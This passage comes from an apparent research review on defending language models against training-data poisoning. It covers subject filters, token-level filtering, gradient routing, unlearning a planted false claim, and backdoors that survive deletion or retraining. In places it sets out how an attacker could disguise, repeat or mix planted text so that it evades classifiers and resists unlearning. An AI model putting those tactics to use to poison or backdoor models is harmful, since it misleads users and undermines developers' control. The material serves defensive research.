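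The classifier only runs on documents that the list has flagged, so it can improve precision but not recall. With the threshold raised to 50%, the two stages removed 0.94% of the pretraining corpus. If the classifier is roughly right at that setting, only about one in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted was on the subject.

A developer could run the classifier on every document instead. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filtering took about 0.2% as much computation as training the model. The classifier read only 8.42% of the documents, so reading all of them would take roughly 3%, assuming they are of similar length. That seems like little extra computation for a filter that doesn't depend on a fixed list of words.

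### Authors who write to be missed

A classifier will also miss some text on the subject, and an attacker can write documents to exploit those gaps. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) makes the general point that attackers are "not static data generators" and will actively try to evade detection. Its remedy is to train detectors on attacks paraphrased by a language model. The developer of a subject filter could do something similar, but would have to guess which disguises attackers will use.

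No published study appears to have tested a pretraining subject filter against an author who was trying to get past it. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of data, such as the poisoned documents that *TRIS* (2026) studies in databases that chatbots search. Paraphrasing got these documents past a check that matches words, and the search still retrieved almost all of them. Paraphrasing hardly affected a check that uses embeddings; with that check alone, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with the original wording and 32% after paraphrasing. This is another reason to prefer a classifier to a keyword list, although the paraphrases were not written specifically to fool the embeddings.

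*TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for image-caption training data against attackers who know how the filter works. In one case, changing both images and text cut the filter's recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. In another, recall fell to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Disguise can therefore weaken an attack, but not always enough to protect the defender. Someone disguising text about a technical subject would face a similar problem, since text that avoids everything specific to the subject may not teach much of it.

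Some poisoned data is hard to detect even for a classifier trained on examples of it. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a classifier labeled fine-tuning samples as clean or as coming from one of four attacks, each aimed at a topic such as Catholicism or Stalin. It labeled 40% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing, and let through between 4,266 and 11,965 poisoned samples per attack. Technical knowledge is probably harder to hide, because the text has to explain it.

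### Short passages in harmless documents

When a long article contains a few sentences on the subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or delete the entire article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

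They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To label tokens, they took an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the filter would catch whole phrases and not just keywords. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

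The filter can use the labels to remove medical tokens from the prediction targets but leave them in the text as context, or it can also replace them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders for filtered tokens. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the largest model trained with document filtering. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering. Token filtering also lets a developer remove one suspicious paragraph that may have been planted and keep the rest of a useful article.

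However, when Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, but the model then loses other abilities and needs more training to recover them. The errors an attacker caused would also not be random. Rathi and Radford warn that some text improves a capability without containing recognisable knowledge of it, so a classifier may miss the most useful tokens. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but say this could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

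### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

Some researchers accept that filters will miss documents and try to control where in the network a model stores a subject. Cloud and colleagues introduced this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. (Igor Shilov also led the mosaic memory experiments.)

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer of the network for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. The developer then sorts the training data into three groups, and the training program treats each group differently:

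- Text labelled as on the subject passes through the whole network, but the program sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights change.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the other weights learn to work without it.
- Unlabelled text, which includes anything the classifier was unsure about, trains the whole network in the usual way.

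After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should delete the subject and leave the rest of the model working.

The method's value depends on the third, unlabelled group, because documents on the subject that the classifier misses are likely to end up there. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group and compared the result with ordinary filtering that missed the same share.

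Ordinary filtering lost much of its effect as soon as it missed a few stories, while selective gradient masking lost its effect much more slowly. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) went undiscovered, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Measured in tokens, the undiscovered text had less than 1% of its normal effect. If the same were true of planted documents, an attacker would need about 150 times as many to go undiscovered. The models tested had 8 million to 64 million parameters, and undiscovered text had less of its normal effect on the larger ones.

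In a more realistic experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model with the least knowledge of biology of the three methods, but with more related knowledge than the strict filter did. The masked model was about 5% less efficient at learning general knowledge than a model trained on everything.

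Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models until they had relearned biology to the level of an unfiltered model. The model trained with masking needed 92 million tokens of biology text, while a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed only 13 million. Strict filtering also required 92 million tokens and weak filtering 85 million, so in this test masking had a clear advantage over unlearning but almost none over filtering.

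*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related method with a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering when every document was correctly labeled. When half of the labels were missing, it worked better. The model without the modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Neither figure could fall to zero, because general language skills help with text on any subject, but a model at 60% still retains a lot of ability.

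### Would the method absorb disguised text?

Both teams explain these results by absorption. Once labelled text has trained the reserved weights to handle a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject should mostly change those weights too, because the model already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Unlabelled Spanish stories produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English stories did. However, both languages produced updates of similar size to the other weights, so update size explains only part of the effect.

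The undiscovered stories were a random sample of the Spanish ones, and nobody had tried to make them look English. Planted text that gets past a classifier may be unlike the text the classifier caught. Planted text helps a model answer a question only if the text and the question have overlapping gradients, and absorption works only if that overlap is in the reserved weights. Text that the classifier misses could still overlap there, since the classifier and the model being trained are different networks. But text that explains the subject in another subject's vocabulary might mainly train the ordinary weights, and the model would then keep what it learned after the reserved weights were deleted.

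A disguise good enough to get a planted document into the harmless group would defeat absorption altogether. The training program switches off the reserved part of the model while the model learns from that group, so the ordinary weights have to learn everything in the document. The developer can reduce this risk by putting only trusted sources in the harmless group, which doesn't have to be large. In the Wikipedia experiment, it contained 10% of the articles on other subjects.

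Experiments on a later stage of training give some reason for hope. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that routing the kinds of cheating a monitor could detect often suppressed kinds it never detected. However, they call their evidence for absorption weak and say the method can fail if what the model learns from detected cases does not carry over to undetected ones. Roland and colleagues also say they have not verified that absorption explains their results. It is not yet known whether absorption works on text written to look unrelated.

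### When the model can look the information up

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a further method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this. But none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, also warns that a model trained without a capability may gain it through online search.

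If a model can look up what a filter removed, some attackers gain nothing by planting that information in its training data. Someone who can write hundreds of accurate pages about a dangerous subject already has the information and can paste it into a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues similarly defend filtering by arguing that a person who can find harmful text through a model's search tool could usually find it without the model.

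The objection is weaker when the attacker wants to affect other people's conversations. The attacker wants users who ask a chatbot about waterproof glue to get the false answer, and those users will not paste in a biography of Ilse Varnholt first. A backdoor has to be in the model before the trigger arrives, and a search tool will not normally supply one. A model also cannot always pick up a capability from one page. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with the abstract that contained the answer in its prompt, which is much easier than a long task that draws on many facts and procedures.

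A developer that hosts its own model also has more control over what the model looks up than over what it has learned. The developer can block a page from the model's search tool the day someone reports it, but a fact in the weights stays until the developer retrains or edits the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject. Developers who release their weights don't have this control, because users decide what the model can read.

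In the Varnholt case, the developer can delete her pages from the training data but not from the web, so a chatbot with a search tool may find one and repeat the claim even if nothing about her remains in its weights.

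## Unlearning a fact that was taught in several wordings

A developer who discovers the Varnholt hoax after training can try to edit the finished model. Unlearning the 250 discovered pages in the strict sense would leave the hoax in place, so the developer needs to target the claim itself. To do this, the developer writes new sentences that credit Varnholt with the glue and trains the model to stop predicting them. This requires no list of the attacker's pages. It works if the model also stops predicting the claim in all of the attacker's wordings and little else changes.

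### Two ways to edit the weights

Ordinary training lowers the loss L, which is the negative log-probability of the text. Gradient ascent changes the weights θ in steps of size η that raise the loss on the forget set F:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; F)

A step on a text k in the forget set changes the log-probability ℓ of any other text q by roughly

Δℓ(q) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(k) · ∇ℓ(q)

This is the earlier formula for learning with its sign reversed. An unlearning step on one sentence about Varnholt also makes other wordings of the claim less probable, because the model uses many of the same weights to predict them. But it also uses some of those weights to predict sentences about real chemists, so it may forget a little about those chemists at each step.

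Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since a probability can always fall further, and too many steps ruin the model. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on a retain set R and minimise

−L(θ; F) + λ L(θ; R)

where a larger λ gives more weight to keeping R. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common variant, pushes less hard on a text once its probability has fallen well below its original value. SimNPO does something similar without needing a copy of the original model for comparison. RMU changes the model's internal activity instead, pushing it in a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set.

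Task-vector unlearning starts with ordinary training. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy has learned those texts almost by heart. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

θ_new = θ − α (θ_overfit − θ)

The developer can make the model forget more by taking more steps of gradient ascent or by raising α, but both do more damage to other knowledge. A fair comparison therefore has to cover a range of settings.

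### One wording against three

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) ran the most direct test of how varied wording affects unlearning, reported in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models on invented facts from two datasets. One has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 people, including the two sentences about Reid Perry's father used earlier. The other has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors.

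The researchers stated each fact in either one text or three paraphrases, choosing separately for the facts they would later unlearn and the facts the model should keep. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors to unlearn the facts chosen for removal, using one or three wordings of each fact that the model had not seen in fine-tuning.

They scored a model's recall of the facts by testing it on new wordings and recording the probability it gave to the correct completion. They did this at each strength of unlearning and plotted the score for the facts to keep against the score for the facts to forget, both as fractions of their starting values. The area under this curve summarises the trade-off. It would be 1 for a method that erased only the target facts and 0.5 for one that erased both groups at the same rate.

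The table averages the scores in the paper's appendix over the two algorithms and the two sizes of forget set:

| Model and dataset | No paraphrases | Only facts to forget paraphrased | Only facts to keep paraphrased | All facts paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, families | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, families | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, families | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
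| Llama2-7B, authors | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, authors | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing only the facts to forget made unlearning harder in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but the average drop was only 0.03, and for Llama2-7B on the author data it was 0.01. Paraphrasing everything made unlearning easier in 18 comparisons and made no difference in the other two, with an average gain of 0.03. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead a model to store facts in a more organised way, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, and that this gives unlearning a clearer target.

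Even in the easier cases, unlearning badly damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B trained without paraphrases gave the right completions in the family dataset an average probability of 0.47. When unlearning had lowered the average for the target facts to 0.10, the average for the facts to keep had fallen to between 0.14 and 0.22. When only the target facts had paraphrases, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.13, so the model had lost nearly everything it had learned about these people.

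An attacker's rewording may matter less in a web corpus, which already states well-known facts in many ways. The closest match in the experiment is the model trained on paraphrases of the facts to keep. Adding paraphrases of the facts to forget lowered its average score only from 0.65 to 0.64. If the same holds for a web corpus, an attacker who plants a claim in many wordings makes it about as hard to unlearn as any other widely repeated fact. Unlearning it would then probably damage mainly facts that the corpus states only once or twice. But the test used only three paraphrases, far fewer than 300, and nobody has repeated it with more.

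### Extra wordings or extra exposure

The experiment does not separate varied wording from repetition. Models trained with and without paraphrases made the same number of passes over their data, so a fact with three paraphrases also got three times as much training. The researchers did not include a comparison model trained on three identical copies of each fact, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of wording. They describe their test as covering frequency as well as wording.

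Whether repetition or variety makes a fact harder to unlearn hardly matters to an attacker, because one who writes 300 pages gets both. It matters more to a defender deciding whether deduplication would help. Removing exact copies will make later unlearning easier if the difficulty comes mainly from repetition, but not if it comes mainly from variety.

All of these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, over five to eight passes through a small dataset. Wu and colleagues used the pretraining objective for the family dataset, which is a little closer to pretraining, but they leave a test on pretrained knowledge to future work. A claim scattered through trillions of tokens might be easier to remove because the model was trained on it less intensively, or harder because it is connected with more of the model's other knowledge.

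In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) pretrained models from scratch, but only small ones, with 20 million to 210 million parameters. Their corpus contained biographies of 10,000 invented people, with questions and answers covering half of them. For one group of people, they included ten times as many biographies, written from randomly chosen templates, so the number of wordings and the number of repetitions again increased together.

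They then used questions and answers to unlearn one detail at a time, such as each person's employer. In the smallest model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on those questions to below 20% for both the frequent and infrequent groups. But when they had the model continue a biography from its opening, its accuracy on the employer was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. The gap between accuracy on the questions and accuracy on the biographies was wider in larger models. Training the model to reply "I don't know" hid even more knowledge, since the model could still complete at least 98% of the biographies.

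If the edited chatbot doesn't mention Varnholt when asked who invented waterproof glue, the developer has therefore learned little, because the model may still supply her name in the middle of an article. Testing should include incomplete sentences in several styles as well as questions.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, whose public training data let them count how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred close together. They compared common facts with rare ones, whose typical counts were at least a hundred times lower. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. In some runs it stopped answering questions about the common facts but did almost as well as before on a true-or-false test of them.

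Common facts tend to have more connections to other knowledge than rare ones, as well as being more frequent. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied such connections in models of 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, using facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning, this relationship reversed. Frequency and connectedness may therefore affect unlearning differently, and the Olmo comparison cannot separate them. The experiment with invented biographies is better evidence on frequency because the researchers chose at random which people's biographies to repeat.

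### Planted claims that share a passage with useful facts

In the experiments described so far, Wu and colleagues gave each fact its own short text. They also trained models on paragraphs that combined many facts about one person, with three versions of each paragraph. They then tried to unlearn one or a few facts per paragraph and keep the rest.

Unlearning barely distinguished between the target facts and the facts to keep. The average score across all models, datasets and algorithms was 0.51, compared with 0.64 when the same facts had separate texts and three paraphrases each. Gemma2-2B scored 0.48, so it lost the facts to keep slightly faster than the target facts. Adding ordinary training on the facts to keep did not solve the problem. With it, Llama2-7B scored between 0.47 and 0.56.

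This could help an attacker who mixes planted claims with useful information. Suppose a page gives accurate melting points and setting times for a dozen rare adhesives and also says that Varnholt invented one of them. If the model learned those figures only from such pages, unlearning the claim may also remove the figures. The developer would then have to choose between leaving the claim in and making the model worse at chemistry.

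The rest of the experiment suggests limits to this tactic. In the family dataset, putting each fact in its own sentence within the paragraph raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.60. Most of the difficulty therefore came from mixing facts within sentences, and a planted sentence in an otherwise legitimate article should be easier to unlearn than a claim mixed into the article's other sentences. The facts to keep also appeared only in the mixed paragraphs. On the web, most useful facts appear on many pages that the attacker does not control, which should help a model keep them.

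Removing everything in a set of paragraphs was easier than removing selected facts, with an average score of 0.57. Varnholt's case is closer to the first task, since nobody needs to preserve her invented birthplace. Mixing better protects a false claim about a real person from removal.

Planted text that resembles ordinary text may cause the same difficulty even in separate documents. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Baluta and colleagues, who found that typical text takes less gradient ascent to remove than text unlike the rest of the training data, but that removing it severely damages the model's other abilities. Removing the unusual text does less damage.

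### Facts that follow from other facts

Like rewordings, facts that together imply a claim can make it redundant. Suppose some pages describe Varnholt as the only chemist at one workshop, and others trace the first waterproof glue to that workshop. No page credits her with the invention, but a model trained on both facts can infer it. Unlearning the sentence "Varnholt invented waterproof glue" may leave both facts in place.

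*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Wu, Chaudhuri and others, formally defines this problem. Unlearning is deep if the target fact cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains by a given set of rules, such as the rule that two children of the same parents are siblings. Unlearning is superficial if the target is removed but can still be deduced.

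The developer could remove every fact that supports the target, but this may destroy too much. Removing one fact from each chain of reasoning that leads to the target is enough. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat this as a minimum-cut problem. They first search the model for these chains, partly by reading candidate names from its internal activity, and discard those that do not imply the target. They then give each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident of it, and choose the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all the remaining chains.

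A test on Harry Potter facts in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B used the 100 targets with the most supporting chains. A forgetting score of 1 means every chain has lost at least one link. Qwen scored 0.80 with gradient ascent on the targets alone, 0.96 when all the supporting facts were unlearned as well, and 0.93 with the minimum cut. But the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same fell from 89% with target-only unlearning to 71% with all supporting facts and 75% with the cut.

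The choice mattered far more for Gemma. Unlearning every supporting fact gave a perfect forgetting score but reduced the model's scores on nearby facts and on a reasoning test to zero. Unlearning the minimum cut kept 91% of nearby answers and most of the reasoning ability, but the forgetting score was only 0.69, compared with 0.55 for unlearning the targets alone. The forgetting scores measure whether the model still knows each supporting fact, which is slightly different from whether it would combine those facts to answer a question.

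A search for chains can miss some of them, just as a search for pages can. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as a search of a reference graph built from the novels. Developers removing a hoax would have no such graph to check against. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

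### Choosing what to forget

An unlearning algorithm can only act on the forget set it receives. Jha and colleagues built forget sets for songs and books by keyword search and found that SimNPO suppressed about as much of other works as of the requested ones. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, introduced in August 2026, also tests a perfect search and other algorithms.

To stand in for a perfect search, they put the test passages in the forget set. SimNPO then reduced the number of passages that models could reproduce from the works requested for suppression by 99.4% on average across six models, but it also reduced the number from works that nobody had asked to suppress by 86.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a reasoning test fell by 38 percentage points, while Olmo-3-7B's barely fell.

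For three of the models, they gave the same forget sets to two other algorithms, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to forget. These are the average results:

| Forget set | Algorithm | Fall in requested works | Fall in other works | Change on general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
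| Keyword search of pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search of pretraining data | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

An imperfect search was therefore enough to remove nearly all the target passages with one algorithm, but it was almost useless with another. None of the combinations was selective. Jha and colleagues suspect this is because the works share so much supporting text that suppressing some suppresses the rest. UNDIAL may instead have taught the models to stop reciting lyrics and literature in general, which would explain why their other abilities survived.

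These results suggest that a developer who knows the planted claim may be able to suppress it with an incomplete forget set, but may also suppress other knowledge. If the model then names the inventors of other products less often, that may do more harm than one false statement about glue. The benchmark measures word-for-word recitation, so it cannot show how precisely the same algorithms would remove a reworded claim.

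### Rewording the forget set

Defenders can vary their wording too, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows why they should. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2 chat model forget ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless data to see whether the authors' names came back. Questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations restored few names, but questions asking for other authors' full names, in the same form as the forgotten questions, restored many more.

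The cause was the uniform wording of the questions about names and their answers. The answers repeated stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" before giving the name. Gradient ascent suppressed these phrases more than it suppressed the names. Once harmless training restored the phrases, the model gave the names again.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many different forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied set, further training on the similar questions no longer restored the names. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so the model lost less of its other knowledge, and an average of three measures of what it knew about the other 190 authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The loss was still large, since the probability score for correct answers about those authors was only 0.06.

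Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this reply. When only the facts to forget had paraphrases, task-vector unlearning scored 0.57 on average with one new wording per fact and 0.61 with three. The higher score was about the same as for a model trained without paraphrases and unlearned with one wording, so the defender's three wordings roughly offset the attacker's three. With gradient ascent, using three wordings recovered a little over half of the score lost to the paraphrases.

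The forget set also does not have to match the training text closely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, applied RMU to a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The original model answered 63.9% correctly. Unlearning with the original scientific texts reduced this to 32.3%, and unlearning with a language model's rewrites of them reduced it to 31.4%. With 30% of the tokens in each text hidden, accuracy fell to 33.8%, but results got worse when more than about 30% were hidden. Scores on general knowledge fell by one or two points in every case.

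The rewrites probably worked because they kept 94.5% of the terms that a language model had judged most important. A developer can apply this to the Varnholt pages by making sure that the forget set covers her name, the glue and the link between them, without trying to reproduce the wording of pages nobody has found. Using rewrites may still damage other knowledge. When the same researchers used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from another model, rewrites removed the content as thoroughly as the original text did, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell to 50.7, compared with 57.2 for the original text.

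Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested forget sets with ordinary imperfections, not ones that someone had tampered with. An attacker who expects unlearning could write the pages most likely to be found so that unlearning them barely weakens the planted claim or badly damages other things the model has learned. Developers can avoid this by writing their own forget sets, provided they have correctly understood what the attacker planted. They cannot write one for a backdoor whose trigger they do not know.

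### Distilling the model after unlearning

Unlearning often hides knowledge that a little fine-tuning can bring back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that this can happen even when the edited model appears to have forgotten completely. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept traces of Korean that its outputs did not reveal.

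A new model with random weights has no such traces. When the researchers trained one to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggests a two-step defence in which the developer applies unlearning to the original model, then uses distillation, which means training a fresh model to reproduce the edited model's predictions. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only gone through unlearning.

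Distilling into a completely fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher α gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

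Distillation may work better than retraining when some planted pages remain undiscovered. Retraining on a page that credits Varnholt teaches the model to predict her name. In distillation, the new model learns to match the edited model's predictions on that page, and if unlearning worked, those predictions give her name a low probability. In their language experiment, Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled pretraining data that was half Korean, and the new models still did not learn Korean well enough to relearn it quickly. Nobody appears to have tested this with a scattered false claim.

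The results were less impressive on a real pretrained model. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, the method slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

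The new model can also learn whatever unlearning failed to remove. If the edited model refuses to answer questions about Varnholt but still completes her biography, as Krishnan and colleagues' models did with invented people, distillation on biographies will teach the new model to complete hers too.

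## Backdoors that outlast deletion and further training

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger has to start any repair from the poisoned documents found so far, whereas one who has noticed the Varnholt hoax at least knows which claim to remove.

### Three meanings of persistence

Researchers who write that a backdoor "persists" can mean any of three things:

- The backdoor survives deletion. The developer removes poisoned samples by retraining or unlearning, and the trigger still works.
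- The backdoor survives further training. The developer deletes nothing, but trains the model on clean data, and the trigger still works.
- The poison survives data cleaning. The developer filters or rewrites the dataset before training, and the model still learns the behaviour.

Planted redundancy is meant to survive deletion and data cleaning, which both aim to leave too little poison for the model to learn from. Further training removes no copies, and a backdoor learned from one document repeated many times could survive it as well as one planted redundantly. Further training matters here mainly because a pretrained model goes through several more stages of it before anyone uses the model, and a backdoor has to last through all of them.

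### Unlearning with every poisoned sample in hand

Removing poisoned data is easiest when the defender has found every poisoned sample. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested this case in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) by giving eight unlearning methods the complete list. They used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was favourable. In most tests they poisoned 1.5% of the data, or 750 images and 375 reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation, which is generous for a large model.

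The researchers tried four kinds of poison. The first lowers the classifier's accuracy on everything. The second makes it misclassify a few particular images. The third is a backdoor that makes GPT-2 give the attacker's chosen verdict on any review containing a trigger word. The fourth adds faint random noise to some samples. This noise is harmless but leaves a measurable trace in the trained model, so it can be used to test whether unlearning has removed a sample's influence.

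No method removed every kind of poison, and none removed the backdoor from GPT-2. For the attack on general accuracy, these are the shares of CIFAR-10 test images that the model classified correctly:

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
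| More training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Whole model retrained on the clean images | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set and stay close to them on everything else. Training for longer on clean images did best in this test, but it usually failed against the targeted attack and the noise. Gradient ascent reduced this model to guessing. It weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but was not as effective on GPT-2.

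The usual check on unlearning would have missed much of this. It uses the model's loss on a deleted sample to infer whether the sample was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on that check, although the noise test still detected traces of the same samples.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simple linear models. Removing poison requires moving the weights further than removing the same number of ordinary samples. The weights also have to move in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates that clean data produces. If this also holds in large networks, the dot product of the gradients from clean text and poison, which determines how much training on one reinforces the other, would be close to zero, so more clean training would do little to weaken a backdoor.

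Redundancy did not cause these failures, since the defender had every poisoned sample and retraining removed the effect. But a developer who cannot afford to retrain may still have a working backdoor after finding every poisoned sample. This result is much worse for defenders than the one in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, where gradient ascent undid most of the damage. The two studies used different attacks and models, so a method that worked on one kind of poison may not work on another.

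### When some of the poison stays hidden

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the harder case, in which the developer has found only part of the bad data. They define α as the fraction of manipulated samples the developer has found, or its recall. Corrective unlearning aims to restore correct behaviour when α is below 1. As with the Varnholt pages, retraining without the known samples is the wrong standard for judging success.

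In the main backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images carried a small patch of white pixels and the label of one fixed class. Goel and colleagues revealed between 10% and 100% of these images to the defender and retrained the classifier without the revealed ones. When fewer than 80% were removed, retraining had no effect on the backdoor, so about 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set, were enough to keep it working. The pattern was similar when the researchers poisoned only 0.2% of the images to begin with, so the number needed is probably well under 100.

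This is the clearest published demonstration of a backdoor surviving retraining because the defender missed some of the poisoned data. It used image classifiers, and every poisoned image carried the same patch, so it tested many copies of one trigger in varied surroundings.

The recall a defender needs rises with the number of samples planted. If 100 images are enough to implant a backdoor and the attacker plants 5,000, the defender must find more than 98% of them. The 80% figure therefore doesn't hold for every attack, though other researchers have treated it as something like a rule. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

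Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures. Retraining helped steadily more as the defender found more of the swapped images, with no sudden threshold. This is probably because the other half of the cats and dogs still had correct labels, which counteracted the false ones, whereas no clean image gave the model any evidence about the white patch. A false claim about a famous chemist should behave more like the swapped labels, and a backdoor with a rare trigger more like the patch.

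Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data, did much better than retraining. With only 10% of the poisoned images, it restored correct answers on pictures with the patch. The 450 images the defender hadn't found didn't protect the backdoor, presumably because they had trained the same few weights as the 50 the defender had. Planting many copies in the data therefore doesn't guarantee redundancy in the model, and a defender who can find the mechanism the copies share may not need to find the rest of them.

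SSD has serious drawbacks, however. It lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by about 9 percentage points, and it did not correct the effect of the swapped labels, which was spread over many more weights. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests on images, it did not fully remove the poison even with the complete list. Goel and colleagues also gave the defender a random sample of the poisoned images and did not test attacks designed to defeat unlearning. An attacker who knows how developers search could make the samples they find differ from the ones they miss.

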